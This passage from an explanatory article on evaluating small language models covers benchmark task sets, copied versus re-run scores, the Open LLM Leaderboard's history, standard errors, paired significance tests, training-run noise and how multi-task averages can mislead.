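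Li also notes that L20-Edu-135M reaches 87.1% of SmolLM-135M's mean with about 2% as many training tokens, but warns that this ratio doesn't measure efficiency. One reason for caution is that guessing alone would give a mean of about 29%. L20-Edu-135M scores about two thirds as many points above that level as SmolLM-135M does.

Li is unusually explicit about the table's limits. The models differ in tokenizer, training data and training history, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the architecture. Li trained the model only once and therefore claims no significance for small differences. Li calls the mean "a compact regression indicator, not a complete measure of language understanding", meaning that developers can use it to detect when a change has made the model worse.

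The released model's score also has some selection bias. Li made the model by blending the base model's weights with those of a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, so it isn't strictly a base model. Li tried six versions, with means from 41.3% to 41.5%, and released the one with the highest mean on the same six tasks that the table reports. The bias is small here, since the base version scored 41.4%, but it grows with the number of versions a developer tries.

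### Copied and re-run scores

Retesting other models takes more work than copying their scores from model cards, but separate tests of the same model can agree closely. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026), a study of a new way to feed tokens into a model, includes its own test of SmolLM2-135M. Its results differ from Li's by five questions on ARC-Easy and by one question each on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and are identical on PIQA. By contrast, published scores for Llama-2-7B on ARC-Challenge span 10 points.

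Developers can still use published scores to check their own set-up. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a family of models trained on a small budget. Their architecture needed a custom connection to the harness, and a fault in that connection could have distorted every score. The developers therefore tested two released models and compared the averages with the published ones. They got 42.23% for MicroLlama, against 42.36% on its model card, and 52.75% for TinyLlama, against 52.99%. Then they ran all the other models in their table through the same connection.

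*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) compares a new 1-billion-parameter model with Pythia-1B and TinyLlama. TinyLlama has no average and no score on three of the seven tasks. Anyone running the model could have filled these gaps, so its scores were probably copied. The new model averages 49.98%, close to Pythia-1B's 50.53%, and the paper presents this as a sign that training went correctly. An error of a point or two in a copied score wouldn't matter for that purpose, but it would matter in a ranking.

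Copying scores is riskier when the test software differs. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, there are more than two dozen programs for running benchmarks, and scores from nominally identical tests can differ by up to 20 points. IBM and its partners have started a public database, EveryEvalEver, which stores each score with the settings behind it and keeps conflicting results side by side. The database can import harness results automatically. If developers fill in the settings, copying a score will become much safer.

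When developers re-run a rival's model, it takes the same test as their own, but that test isn't always fair to it. Interconnects' *Building on evaluation quicksand* describes having to re-run even open models such as Llama to find out how good they are, and adds that open models often lose points because the test doesn't match how their developers trained them. For a small base model, the most likely mismatch is a multiple-choice test that requires it to answer with a letter.

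### Choosing training data and an architecture

A developer choosing between two datasets can train the same model on each and compare the scores. The two models then have the same size, tokenizer and number of training tokens, so a difference in scores is much easier to attribute to the data than it is between released models.

In *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues used this method at NVIDIA to decide how to build a training set. They compared models of 2 or 8 billion parameters by their average score on six zero-shot harness tasks. For a 2-billion-parameter model, removing duplicate documents raised the average from 57.2% to 58.9%, and filtering out low-quality text raised it to 59.5%. Keeping the older of two near-duplicate documents gave 60.5%, compared with 58.9% for keeping the newer one.

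Parmar and colleagues based some of their other choices on much smaller differences. A method for selecting documents that resemble Wikipedia and books improved the average score by only 0.14 points. The average was 54.55% when they kept 80% of the documents, 54.25% at 87.5% and 54.71% at 95%, and they call 95% optimal. There is no obvious reason why the middle setting should be the worst, so chance may explain the whole pattern.

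The dataset a developer chooses can also depend on which task they look at. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared models trained on human-written text with models trained on a simplified version of it. At 256 million parameters, the model trained on the original text scored 3 points higher on ARC-Easy, but models trained on the simplified text did slightly better on PIQA at every size.

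Developers test architectures in the same way. In *Integral Transformer*, Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025) compared four versions of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. They trained a 125-million-parameter model with each version on 28 billion tokens, then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with the most promising versions on 128 billion tokens. Averaged over eight tasks, their own version scored 41.2% at the small size, compared with 39.8% for the standard version, and 48.9% at the large size, compared with 47.2%.

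Nearly half of the new version's lead at the small size comes from BoolQ, where the score rose from 57.1% to 62.2%. Always answering "yes" would score about as well, so the gain may not reflect better reading. At the large size, every version scored between 62.1% and 62.3% on BoolQ. The new version still had the highest average at that size, which is better evidence in its favour than its lead at the small size.

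Developers sometimes drop tasks that don't separate their models. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight ways of training on a limited amount of text. It left out ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA because the scores were almost identical, LAMBADA because every model scored 0%, and SciQ because scores were near chance. It kept five tasks on which scores varied by at least 2 points and the ranking of the models was plausible given how well they predicted unseen text.

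This makes the table more readable but weakens it as evidence. Tasks picked because they agree with another measure can't independently confirm that measure. COPA, one of the five tasks and a test of cause and effect, could also show a 2-point spread by chance, because the harness version has only 100 questions. The paper suggests that SciQ was too hard because it requires finding a passage, but the harness normally puts the passage in the prompt, so the cause may instead be a fault in the set-up.

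### Following a training run and checking compression

Developers test checkpoints during training to see whether the model is still improving, so they need scores that rise above chance early. *IronLLM* (2026), a paper on small models for robots and other devices, reports that most benchmarks are too hard for a model of about 0.6 billion parameters. The model's developers therefore tracked early training with cloze scores as well as ordinary multiple-choice scores.

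The SmolLM2 models show why cloze scores are needed. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* tested the versions with 135 million and 360 million parameters, which had been trained on about 2 trillion and 4 trillion tokens. Both scored between 24% and 26% on MMLU, whether the prompt contained five solved examples or none, but they reached 43% and 56% on HellaSwag. A developer who followed only such MMLU scores would have seen almost no improvement during training.

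Developers run the same tasks before and after compression, which shrinks a finished model by storing its numbers less precisely. The result can depend on the scoring rule, as it did for SmolLM2-1.7B. Many developers also report perplexity, but IBM Research found it reported per token, per word and per byte, which makes figures from different models hard to compare.

Suppose two models with different tokenizers predict a text equally well, at 0.8 bits per byte. If the first model's tokens average 4.5 bytes, its perplexity per token is 2 to the power of 0.8 × 4.5, or about 12. If the second model's tokens average 3.5 bytes, its perplexity per token is about 7. Comparing one model before and after compression avoids this problem because the tokenizer stays the same.

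### DCLM CORE and nanochat

Developers can also use a score as a target. nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open code for training a small language model from scratch, has a leaderboard for the time needed to match GPT-2. The measure is CORE, an average over 22 tasks that comes from DCLM, a project for comparing training datasets. nanochat's *base eval*, a guide to its test program, gives the formula:

centred accuracy = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

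CORE is the unweighted mean of the centred accuracies. A score of 62.5% on a task with four answer choices becomes 0.5, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. GPT-2's CORE is 0.2565, so on average it gets about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score. CORE is on a different scale from the means in Li's table, and nanochat computes it with its own program instead of the harness.

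OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 168 hours for about $43,000, according to a note by Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes. By the end of January 2026, nanochat could beat GPT-2's CORE score in 3.04 hours for about $73. An entry from 5 February cut the time to 2.76 hours. The winning models score between 0.2578 and 0.2602, only slightly above GPT-2, so a small error in the score could decide whether a run counts.

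*nanochat d24 base champion*, a hobbyist's model card, documents its CORE test more carefully than many papers do. It reports that the test scored 91,032 questions and skipped five that were too long, all from one language-identification task. The test skipped the same five for all three checkpoints the hobbyist compared.

### How different are the task sets?

These reports all compare small models, but no two of them use the same task set:

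| Report | Tasks | Solved examples | Score | Software | Other models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 6: ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, LAMBADA, PIQA, WinoGrande | 0 | acc_norm on four, acc on two | harness 0.4.12 | re-run |
| *HobbyLM* | 7: Li's set without LAMBADA, plus BoolQ and OpenBookQA | 0 | acc_norm if available, otherwise acc | harness 0.4.9.1 | re-run |
| *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* | 7: Li's set without HellaSwag, plus LogiQA and SciQ | – | adjusted for length if available | harness 0.4.0 | probably copied |
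| Kobyzev and colleagues | 8: HobbyLM's set plus MMLU | 0 | accuracy | harness | own models only |
| Parmar and colleagues | 6: Li's set without ARC-Challenge, plus RACE | 0 | accuracy | harness | own models only |
| *IronLLM* | 19, including mathematics, code and Chinese | 0 to 8 | varies by task | one pipeline for all models | re-run |
| nanochat | 22 (CORE) | varies by task | centred accuracy | own program | GPT-2 as the target |

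ARC-Easy, PIQA and WinoGrande appear in all of the first six sets. A reader can compare individual scores on these tasks across reports if the settings match, but not the averages, which cover different tasks. HobbyLM's average includes BoolQ, where even a poor model can reach 62%, and Li's includes LAMBADA, where a poor model can score close to zero.

According to Interconnects, the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models, has built its testing library around the OLMES standard. Its scores can therefore be based on different prompts and task formulations from the harness defaults.

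### The Open LLM Leaderboard

For almost two years, developers could rely on one public table with a fixed set of tasks. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the Open LLM Leaderboard began when a team at the company tried to reproduce published scores and found it nearly impossible. The team decided to run every model itself, with the same questions in the same order, and launched the leaderboard in 2023. The leaderboard used one version of the harness throughout, so people who ran a newer version themselves could get different results.

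The first version of the leaderboard settled on six tasks: ARC-Challenge with 25 solved examples, HellaSwag with 10, MMLU, WinoGrande and GSM8K with five each, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, in its zero-shot form. It ranked models by the plain average of the six scores. The leaderboard later dropped these settings, but *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a study of fine-tuning data, still reports all six tasks with the same numbers of examples.

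By mid-2024, Hugging Face had tested about 7,500 models and replaced all six tasks. It gave three reasons. The best models had reached human level on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Some models showed signs of contamination, especially on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. And some tests had errors, such as a GSM8K setting that cut off a model's answer at the first colon.

The new tasks were much harder:

- **MMLU-Pro:** a revised MMLU with ten answers per question
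- **GPQA:** science questions at doctoral level
- **MuSR:** long puzzles, such as murder mysteries of about 1,000 words
- **MATH:** only the hardest competition problems in the set
- **IFEval:** instructions about form, such as including a given keyword
- **BBH:** 23 difficult tasks in reasoning and language

Hugging Face also rescaled each score before averaging, so that chance became 0 and a perfect score 100, much as CORE does.

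The change suited large chat models better than small base models. Hugging Face noted that most models scored close to chance on GPQA, that few beat chance on MuSR, and that IFEval favoured models trained to follow instructions. A 135-million-parameter base model is unlikely to show any ability on such tasks, which helps explain why developers of small models still use the older ones.

A fault in even a central table can affect thousands of scores. In February 2025, Hugging Face re-scored 3,751 models because its program had rejected some correct MATH answers over their formatting, according to TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. Some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

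The leaderboard stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the leaderboard's creators considered it obsolete because models were improving at reasoning and at acting as agents, which the six tasks did not test well. The second version had ranked 4,576 models by then. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page puts the total since 2023 at over 11,000.

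When burtenshaw announced the closure on Hugging Face's site and recommended other leaderboards, one user objected that independent developers no longer had anywhere to compare their own models with others. The old results remain available, but developers have to run the comparison themselves for any newer small model.

### What the table leaves uncontrolled

Models that take the same test can still differ in other ways, and the largest difference is often the number of training tokens. In the *HobbyLM* comparison, the ranking follows training tokens more closely than parameter count, and the models ahead of HobbyLM-500M were trained on 7.5 to 900 times as many tokens. Size and tokens can also rise together within one family. SmolLM2's three models, from smallest to largest, were trained on about 2, 4 and 11 trillion tokens, so the largest model's better scores can't be credited to its size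 alone.

Training data affects some tasks more than others. L20-Edu-135M trails SmolLM-135M by one question on ARC-Challenge but by almost 12 points on LAMBADA. A training set of mostly educational web pages would produce that pattern. Developers also differ in how carefully they remove test questions from their data. Li searched the last 3 billion tokens for overlaps with the six tasks and removed 23 examples.

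Token counts aren't exactly comparable between models with different tokenizers, because one model's token may hold more text than another's. L20-Edu-135M uses SmolLM2-135M's tokenizer and has almost the same number of parameters, so these two models are the closest to a controlled comparison in Li's table, though their data and training length still differ.

A model's parameter count can be misleading too, since it includes the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The 50-million-parameter models trained for *Super Tiny Language Models* (Guertler, Hillier and colleagues, 2024) use about 25 million parameters for embeddings. L20-Edu-135M has 28 million in its table and 106 million in the layers that process the text. Pythia-160M has more parameters in total, but its separate input and output tables leave only about 85 million for its layers. Mixture-of-experts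 models such as HobbyLM use only some of their parameters for each token, so two such models can have the same total and do very different amounts of computation.

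## How big must a difference between two models be before it means something?

A model that scores 41.5% on a set of tasks isn't necessarily better than one that scores 41.0%, because chance affects the scores in two ways. A test has a limited number of questions, and a different set of equally good questions would give slightly different scores. Training also starts from random numbers and goes through the data in a random order, so a second run of the same recipe would produce a slightly different model.

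Someone choosing between two released models only has to consider chance in the selection of questions, because the weights are fixed. Chance differences between training runs also matter for a claim that one dataset or architecture is better than another.

### Error from a limited number of questions

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

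For a model that scores 30% on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,172) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from about 27.4% to 32.6%.

The difference between two scores has a larger error than either score alone. If SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of two models tested separately, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 1.4 times the error of one score when the two are similar. The last column of this table multiplies that by 1.96 to give the gap needed at the 95% level, using scores typical of small models:

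| Task | Questions | Typical score | Standard error | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 30% | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 60% | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 50% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | 50% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 70% | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 55% | 1.4 | 3.9 |

On WinoGrande, the best and worst of the seven models in Li's comparison are 3.7 points apart, so even that gap falls just short.

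An average over tasks is more precise because lucky and unlucky errors partly cancel. If the errors on the six tasks are independent, the standard error of the mean is

√(1.3² + 1.0² + 0.5² + 0.7² + 1.1² + 1.4²) / 6 ≈ 0.43 points

Two models' mean scores must therefore differ by about 1.2 points before the difference is meaningful. SmolLM2-135M's lead of 1.5 points over SmolLM-135M is large enough, but L20-Edu-135M's half-point lead over OPT-125M could easily be luck.

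*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary supply of similar ones, so a score has sampling error even when the model has answered every question. The standard error then describes how well the score reflects the model's underlying skill. The score would have no sampling error for someone who cared only about these particular 1,172 questions, but hardly anyone does.

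The formula also assumes that questions are independent, which fails when several share a passage. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that correcting for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For the harder half of RACE, the correction only raised it from 0.46 to 0.51. The formula may instead overstate the error on WinoGrande, because a model's total varies less if it prefers the same answer in both sentences of a pair.

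### The error that the harness prints

For acc, acc_norm and other plain averages, EleutherAI's code divides the standard deviation of the results on individual questions by √n. When every result is 0 or 1, this gives practically the same value as the formula above.

Other scores, such as perplexity, have no such simple formula, so the harness uses the bootstrap. It draws n results at random from the n it has, so that some questions appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the score. It repeats this many times and reports the standard deviation of the recomputed scores as the standard error. The default is 100,000 repetitions, according to the lm-evaluation-harness reference page *entry points*, and setting the number to zero turns off all standard errors. Biderman and colleagues describe the harness's default errors as bootstrapped, but the current code uses the formula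 for ordinary accuracy.

According to EleutherAI's *Releases*, the harness uses the pooled variance to calculate the standard error for a group of tasks, such as MMLU's subjects. Pooling averages the variance within each subject, so the error doesn't grow just because some subjects are harder than others.

The number after the "±" in a harness table is one standard error. But Biderman and colleagues' paper on the harness gives Llama-2-7B's score on ARC-Challenge as 43.5 ± 2.84%, where 2.84 is 1.96 standard errors, the margin for a 95% interval. A reader who mistakes the harness's figure for a 95% margin will think the score is about twice as precise as it is.

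### Comparing two models on the same questions

The harness calculates each model's standard error separately, but the two models being compared normally answer the same questions. A question that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and affects the difference between them much less.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions, with these invented results:

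| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 450 | 100 |
| A wrong | 70 | 380 |

Model A scores 55% and model B scores 52%. If the two had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the 3-point difference would be 2.2 points. The difference could then be due to chance, because it is smaller than two standard errors, or 4.4 points.

A paired comparison uses only the 170 questions on which one model is right and the other wrong. If the models were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss, and A would win 85 on average, with a standard deviation of √170 / 2, or 6.5. A won 100, which is 2.3 standard deviations above that average. Luck alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.2 points to 1.3, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 5.5 points.

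This calculation is McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same data. If A alone is right on b questions and B alone on c, the test computes

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here that is 30² / 170 = 5.3, which is above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious version, which subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring it. That gives 4.9, which is still significant.

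Miller gives a general formula for the paired standard error, in which r is the correlation between the two models' results:

SE = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 r SE_A SE_B )

In the example r is about 0.66. With a correlation of 0.5 on every task, the gap needed between two six-task means would fall from 1.2 points to about 0.8. (In a worked example, Miller says that a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a third, but the formula gives a half.)

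Miller recommends the paired test wherever practicable, since it needs no further model runs once both models have been evaluated on the same questions. It does require each model's result on every question, which published tables don't include. The harness can save these results, so developers can use the paired test if they re-run the other models instead of copying their scores.

### Real differences that a test misses

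A difference that fails the test may still be real. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For a paired test at the 5% level, the smallest difference that meets this aim is roughly

2.8 × √( d / n )

where d is the share of questions on which exactly one of the models is right. If d is 17%, as in the example, two models must truly differ by 1.2 points on HellaSwag, 3.4 on ARC-Challenge and 5.2 on OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions. Most changes to a training recipe have smaller effects than that on a single task.

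Card and colleagues found the same problem in GLUE, a collection of language tasks from the BERT era. On MRPC, a GLUE task with 1,725 test questions, the average claimed improvement was 0.63 points, but a new model would have had to beat the best existing one by about 1.6 points for the test to detect the improvement reliably. They estimate that about half of the improvements they collected would have been statistically significant.

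A weak test exaggerates the differences it finds. If the true difference is 1 point and only observed differences above 3 points count as significant, every significant result will be more than three times the true difference. A surprisingly large gain on a small task is therefore a reason to repeat the comparison on more questions.

### Noise from the training run

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, measured training noise directly. They trained ten models with the architecture of Llama-2-7B on 210 billion tokens each. The data and its order were the same every time, and only the random seed that sets the starting weights differed. These are results from the end of training, next to the error from the questions:

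| Task | Mean score | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error from the questions | Gap needed between two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 39.7% | 0.87 | 1.40 | 2.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.1% | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 76.9% | 0.39 | 1.02 | 1.1 |
| Social IQa | 46.7% | 0.51 | 1.13 | 1.4 |
| COPA | 78.8% | 2.04 | 4.23 | 5.7 |
| MMLU, letters | 25.9% | 0.49 | 0.37 | 1.4 |
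| MMLU, cloze | 37.5% | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.3 |

The fourth column converts Madaan and colleagues' 95% intervals, averaged over all their checkpoints, into standard errors. The last column is 1.96 × √2 times the standard deviation, and two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than this only 5% of the time. Each standard deviation is estimated from ten runs, so it could easily be off by a quarter.

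Madaan and colleagues correctly conclude that the variation between seeds is generally well below the 95% interval, but that interval extends almost two standard errors each way. On several tasks, the spread between runs is around half of one standard error due to the choice of questions. It exceeds one standard error on MMLU when models answer with letters, where these models still scored close to chance.

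The two kinds of error also overlap, so adding them would count part of the noise twice. Two equally good runs get different questions right, and on a short test those differences don't fully cancel. If the runs disagreed on 17% of the ARC-Challenge questions, that alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.85 points between runs, close to the 0.87 observed. Much of the apparent training noise on small tasks may therefore come from having so few questions.

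Because the data order was fixed, the experiment could have missed some of the noise. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) suggests that it didn't miss much. The study trained 300-million-parameter models five times with new starting weights, five times with a new data order, and five times with both. The standard deviation of the loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.0076 with new weights, 0.0072 with a new data order, and 0.0082 with both, so changing both produced only slightly more variation than changing one. But these runs were very short, and variation in loss may not match variation in accuracy.

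### Repeated runs of smaller models

The most extensive evidence for smaller models comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which extended EleutherAI's Pythia family to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run had new starting weights and differently shuffled data. When tested with the harness, runs of the same size generally had similar accuracy but often chose different answers. Agreement between runs on ARC-Easy and SciQ was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the runs choose each of four options about equally often, this means two runs pick the same answer on about five questions in eight.

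Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in loss during training and unusually low scores at the end. A standard deviation doesn't describe this kind of failure well. A developer who had trained only one of those two couldn't have known from its scores that the recipe usually works better.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports larger differences for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, where random starting weights or data order can change accuracy by 2% to 4%. This may not conflict with Madaan and colleagues' results, because the best and worst of ten runs typically lie about three standard deviations apart, which would be 2.6 points for their ARC-Challenge results.

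Averages over several tasks vary less than scores on single tasks. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports three repeats of the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training, each on different data. ARC-Easy scores ranged from 73.8% to 75.1%, but the ten-task average stayed between 55.5% and 55.7%. These ranges probably understate the noise, because the three runs shared the first nine tenths of training. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three complete runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, which averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5%. With that much variation, two single runs would need to be about 0.7 points apart before the difference meant something. Parmar and colleagues reported a far smaller gain, 0.14 points, for one way of selecting documents.

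In the 3-billion-parameter experiment, the researchers also trained a pair of models for each seed, one normally and one first on artificial sequences of nested brackets. The gains from the bracket training were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so they varied less than the scores. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the change ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single seed could have suggested either that the bracket training helped or that it didn't.

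Fine-tuning can be noisier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a 2026 study, repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error on a 1,000-question benchmark. Madaan and colleagues' figures therefore can't be used to estimate the noise in fine-tuned models.

### Why one run cannot show this noise

Running every question in a test removes only the error that comes from using a subset. The harness calculates its standard error from one model's answers, so it doesn't measure how much the score would change if the model were trained again. If HellaSwag had a million questions, its standard error would shrink to 0.05 points, but one training run could still score higher than another by luck.

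Most reports include only one training run per model because a second run takes as much compute as the first. *onóna* (2026), a study of a new embedding design, compares sixteen models on eight tasks with a single run each. It includes two pairs of repeated runs from separate experiments, but states that they are not uncertainty estimates for the main results. Outsiders can't repeat a released model's training run unless they have its data, its code and enough computing power. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints of one run takes less compute, but it is only a partial substitute for repeated runs.

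Some developers repeat one recipe and compare the spread in its scores with the differences between recipes. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), which compares ways to train with 4-bit numbers, ran one recipe three times and used the range of scores on each task to estimate the noise. It warns that three runs may understate the variation. The warning is justified because the range of three runs averages only 1.7 standard deviations, and two new runs of the same recipe would differ by more than that almost a quarter of the time.

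*Peri-LN* (2025), which compares places to put a model's normalisation layers, averages each model's harness scores over five seeds. The averages leave out runs that diverged (training broke down), so a reader also needs to know how often each design failed.

### Testing many pairs of models

A 5% significance level allows one false alarm in twenty tests, so a large table will contain some. If seven models were equally good, testing all 21 pairs would still produce about one significant difference on average, and testing them on each of six tasks would produce about six.

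The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 21 pairs, it raises the gap needed between two unpaired six-task means from 1.2 to about 1.8 points. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but more real differences go undetected.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences that a report calls significant. It uses the p-value of each difference, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. The method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its position in the list times 0.05 / m. The differences with that p-value and all earlier ones count as significant. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) applies the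 method to McNemar tests between many pairs of chat models. Most differences remained significant, but those between models with nearly equal scores did not.

Choosing the best of several versions causes the same problem even if nobody runs a significance test. Suppose a developer trains one model with each of six equally good recipes, and average scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. The winner will score about 0.3 points above the typical model by luck alone. Retraining with the winning recipe and a new seed gives a score without that advantage.

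## What does an average over many tasks hide?

Two models can have almost the same average and quite different scores behind it. TinyLlama-1.1B averages 55.4% and OLMo-1B 55.1% over the ten OLMES tasks in Gu and colleagues' results from 2024, with five solved examples in the prompt. The last two columns of this table rescale each score, as CORE does, so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100:

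| Task | OLMo-1B | TinyLlama | OLMo-1B's lead | OLMo-1B, rescaled | TinyLlama, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 38.6 | 38.1 | +0.5 | 18.1 | 17.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 68.3 | 69.5 | −1.2 | 57.7 | 59.3 |
| BoolQ | 51.3 | 63.6 | −12.3 | 2.6 | 27.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 62.2 | 61.1 | +1.1 | 52.8 | 51.4 |
| HellaSwag | 65.2 | 60.8 | +4.4 | 53.6 | 47.7 |
| MMLU | 33.4 | 33.6 | −0.2 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
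| OpenBookQA | 47.6 | 45.0 | +2.6 | 30.1 | 26.7 |
| PIQA | 74.1 | 71.7 | +2.4 | 48.2 | 43.4 |
| Social IQa | 51.5 | 50.4 | +1.1 | 27.3 | 25.6 |
| WinoGrande | 59.3 | 60.1 | −0.8 | 18.6 | 20.2 |
| Average | 55.1 | 55.4 | −0.2 | 32.0 | 33.0 |

OLMo-1B wins six of the ten tasks by a combined 12.1 points, but TinyLlama leads by 12.3 points on BoolQ alone, so TinyLlama comes out ahead in every average of these tasks that includes BoolQ. Without BoolQ, OLMo-1B averages 55.6% and TinyLlama 54.5%. OLMo-1B has the higher average in 485 of the 511 sets that can be formed from those nine tasks.

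BoolQ is a bad task for comparing these two models, because always answering "yes" would score 62%, which TinyLlama barely beats and OLMo-1B falls well short of. The 12-point gap between them may only reflect how often each model answers "yes".

The two models are best treated as tied. With this many questions, their ten-task averages would have to differ by about 1.3 points before luck became an unlikely explanation. Winning six of the ten tasks doesn't show that one model is better either, since ten flips of a fair coin give at least six heads 38% of the time.

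### Where the weights come from

A plain average weights ten tasks equally, but a task has more influence when the models' scores on it vary more. Across Gu and colleagues' 15 models, the standard deviation of the scores is 17 points on ARC-Challenge and 5 on PIQA. A typical gap between models on ARC-Challenge therefore changes the average more than three times as much as a typical gap on PIQA.

The imbalance is worse among very small models. In Li's comparison of seven such models, the best and worst LAMBADA scores are 30.6 points apart, a gap that can shift the six-task mean by 5.1 points. The gap in WinoGrande scores can shift it by only 0.6 points.

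The score a model would get by guessing also differs between tasks. A model can gain 50 points over guessing on a two-option task such as BoolQ, and 75 on a four-option task such as HellaSwag. A plain average treats a point on each as equal, although a point on BoolQ is a larger share of the possible gain. Rescaling the scores so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100 corrects this, but it also doubles every lead on a two-option task. TinyLlama's lead on BoolQ grows to 24.6 points, and its lead in the average grows from 0.2 to 1.0.

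A task on which both models guess adds only noise to the average. Suppose one model truly leads by 3 points on each of five tasks, and each lead has an error of 1.5 points. The average lead is 3 points, with an error of 0.67. Adding a sixth task on which both models guess lowers the lead to 2.5 points and the error only to 0.61. One such task does little harm, but five would reduce the lead from 4.5 times its error to 3.2 times.

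An average over similar tasks counts the same ability more than once. Kearns compared 19 subtasks of BBH, a set of hard reasoning and language tasks, across models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The least similar pair of subtasks had a rank correlation of 0.11. Two subtasks about recalling attributes from a list had a correlation of 0.93, so an average that includes both nearly counts one of them twice.

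The two halves of ARC have a similar effect in Li's table, where they make up a third of the mean. L20-Edu-135M leads OPT-125M by half a point only because the halves count as separate tasks. With a single averaged ARC score, OPT-125M would lead by 43.0% to 42.0%.

Choosing a task set therefore means choosing weights, and every task left out gets a weight of zero. Biderman and colleagues discuss a broader form of this problem, the "benchmark lottery", a term from a 2021 paper by Dehghani and others. Once a benchmark becomes popular, its quirks start to define what counts as a good model.

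### Other ways to combine scores

Several methods aim to fix one or another of these problems. Applied to the same ten pairs of scores, they don't agree on a winner:

| Method | How it works | OLMo-1B | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | mean of the raw scores | 55.1 | 55.4 |
| Rescaling from chance | mean of the rescaled scores | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| z-scores | distance from the 15 models' mean on each task, in standard deviations | −1.1 | −1.1 |
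| Category means | mean within science, common sense and reading, then across the three | 53.6 | 57.0 |
| Mean rank | average place among the 15 models (lower is better) | 13.4 | 13.6 |
| Win rate | share of comparisons won against the other 14 models | 11% | 10% |

Rescaled scores depend on the baseline chosen as chance. If the baseline for BoolQ is the 62% from always answering "yes", OLMo-1B scores below it. Qian and colleagues' version of rescaling sets all scores below the baseline to zero, which puts OLMo-1B ahead of TinyLlama on average, 31.8 to 30.7. If scores can go negative, TinyLlama leads by 30.7 to 28.9. Setting low scores to zero would also hide a tiny model's progress from 21% to 25% on ARC-Challenge.

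With z-scores, every task has the same spread, so none can dominate the average because its scores vary more. However, this magnifies differences on tasks where the models hardly differ. In Li's table, the WinoGrande differences, which are mostly noise, would count as much as the large differences on LAMBADA. Min-max rescaling, a related method, gives the worst model on each task 0 and the best 1, so a single outlier can set the scale. Qian and colleagues note that scores from either method have no absolute meaning. A model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison.

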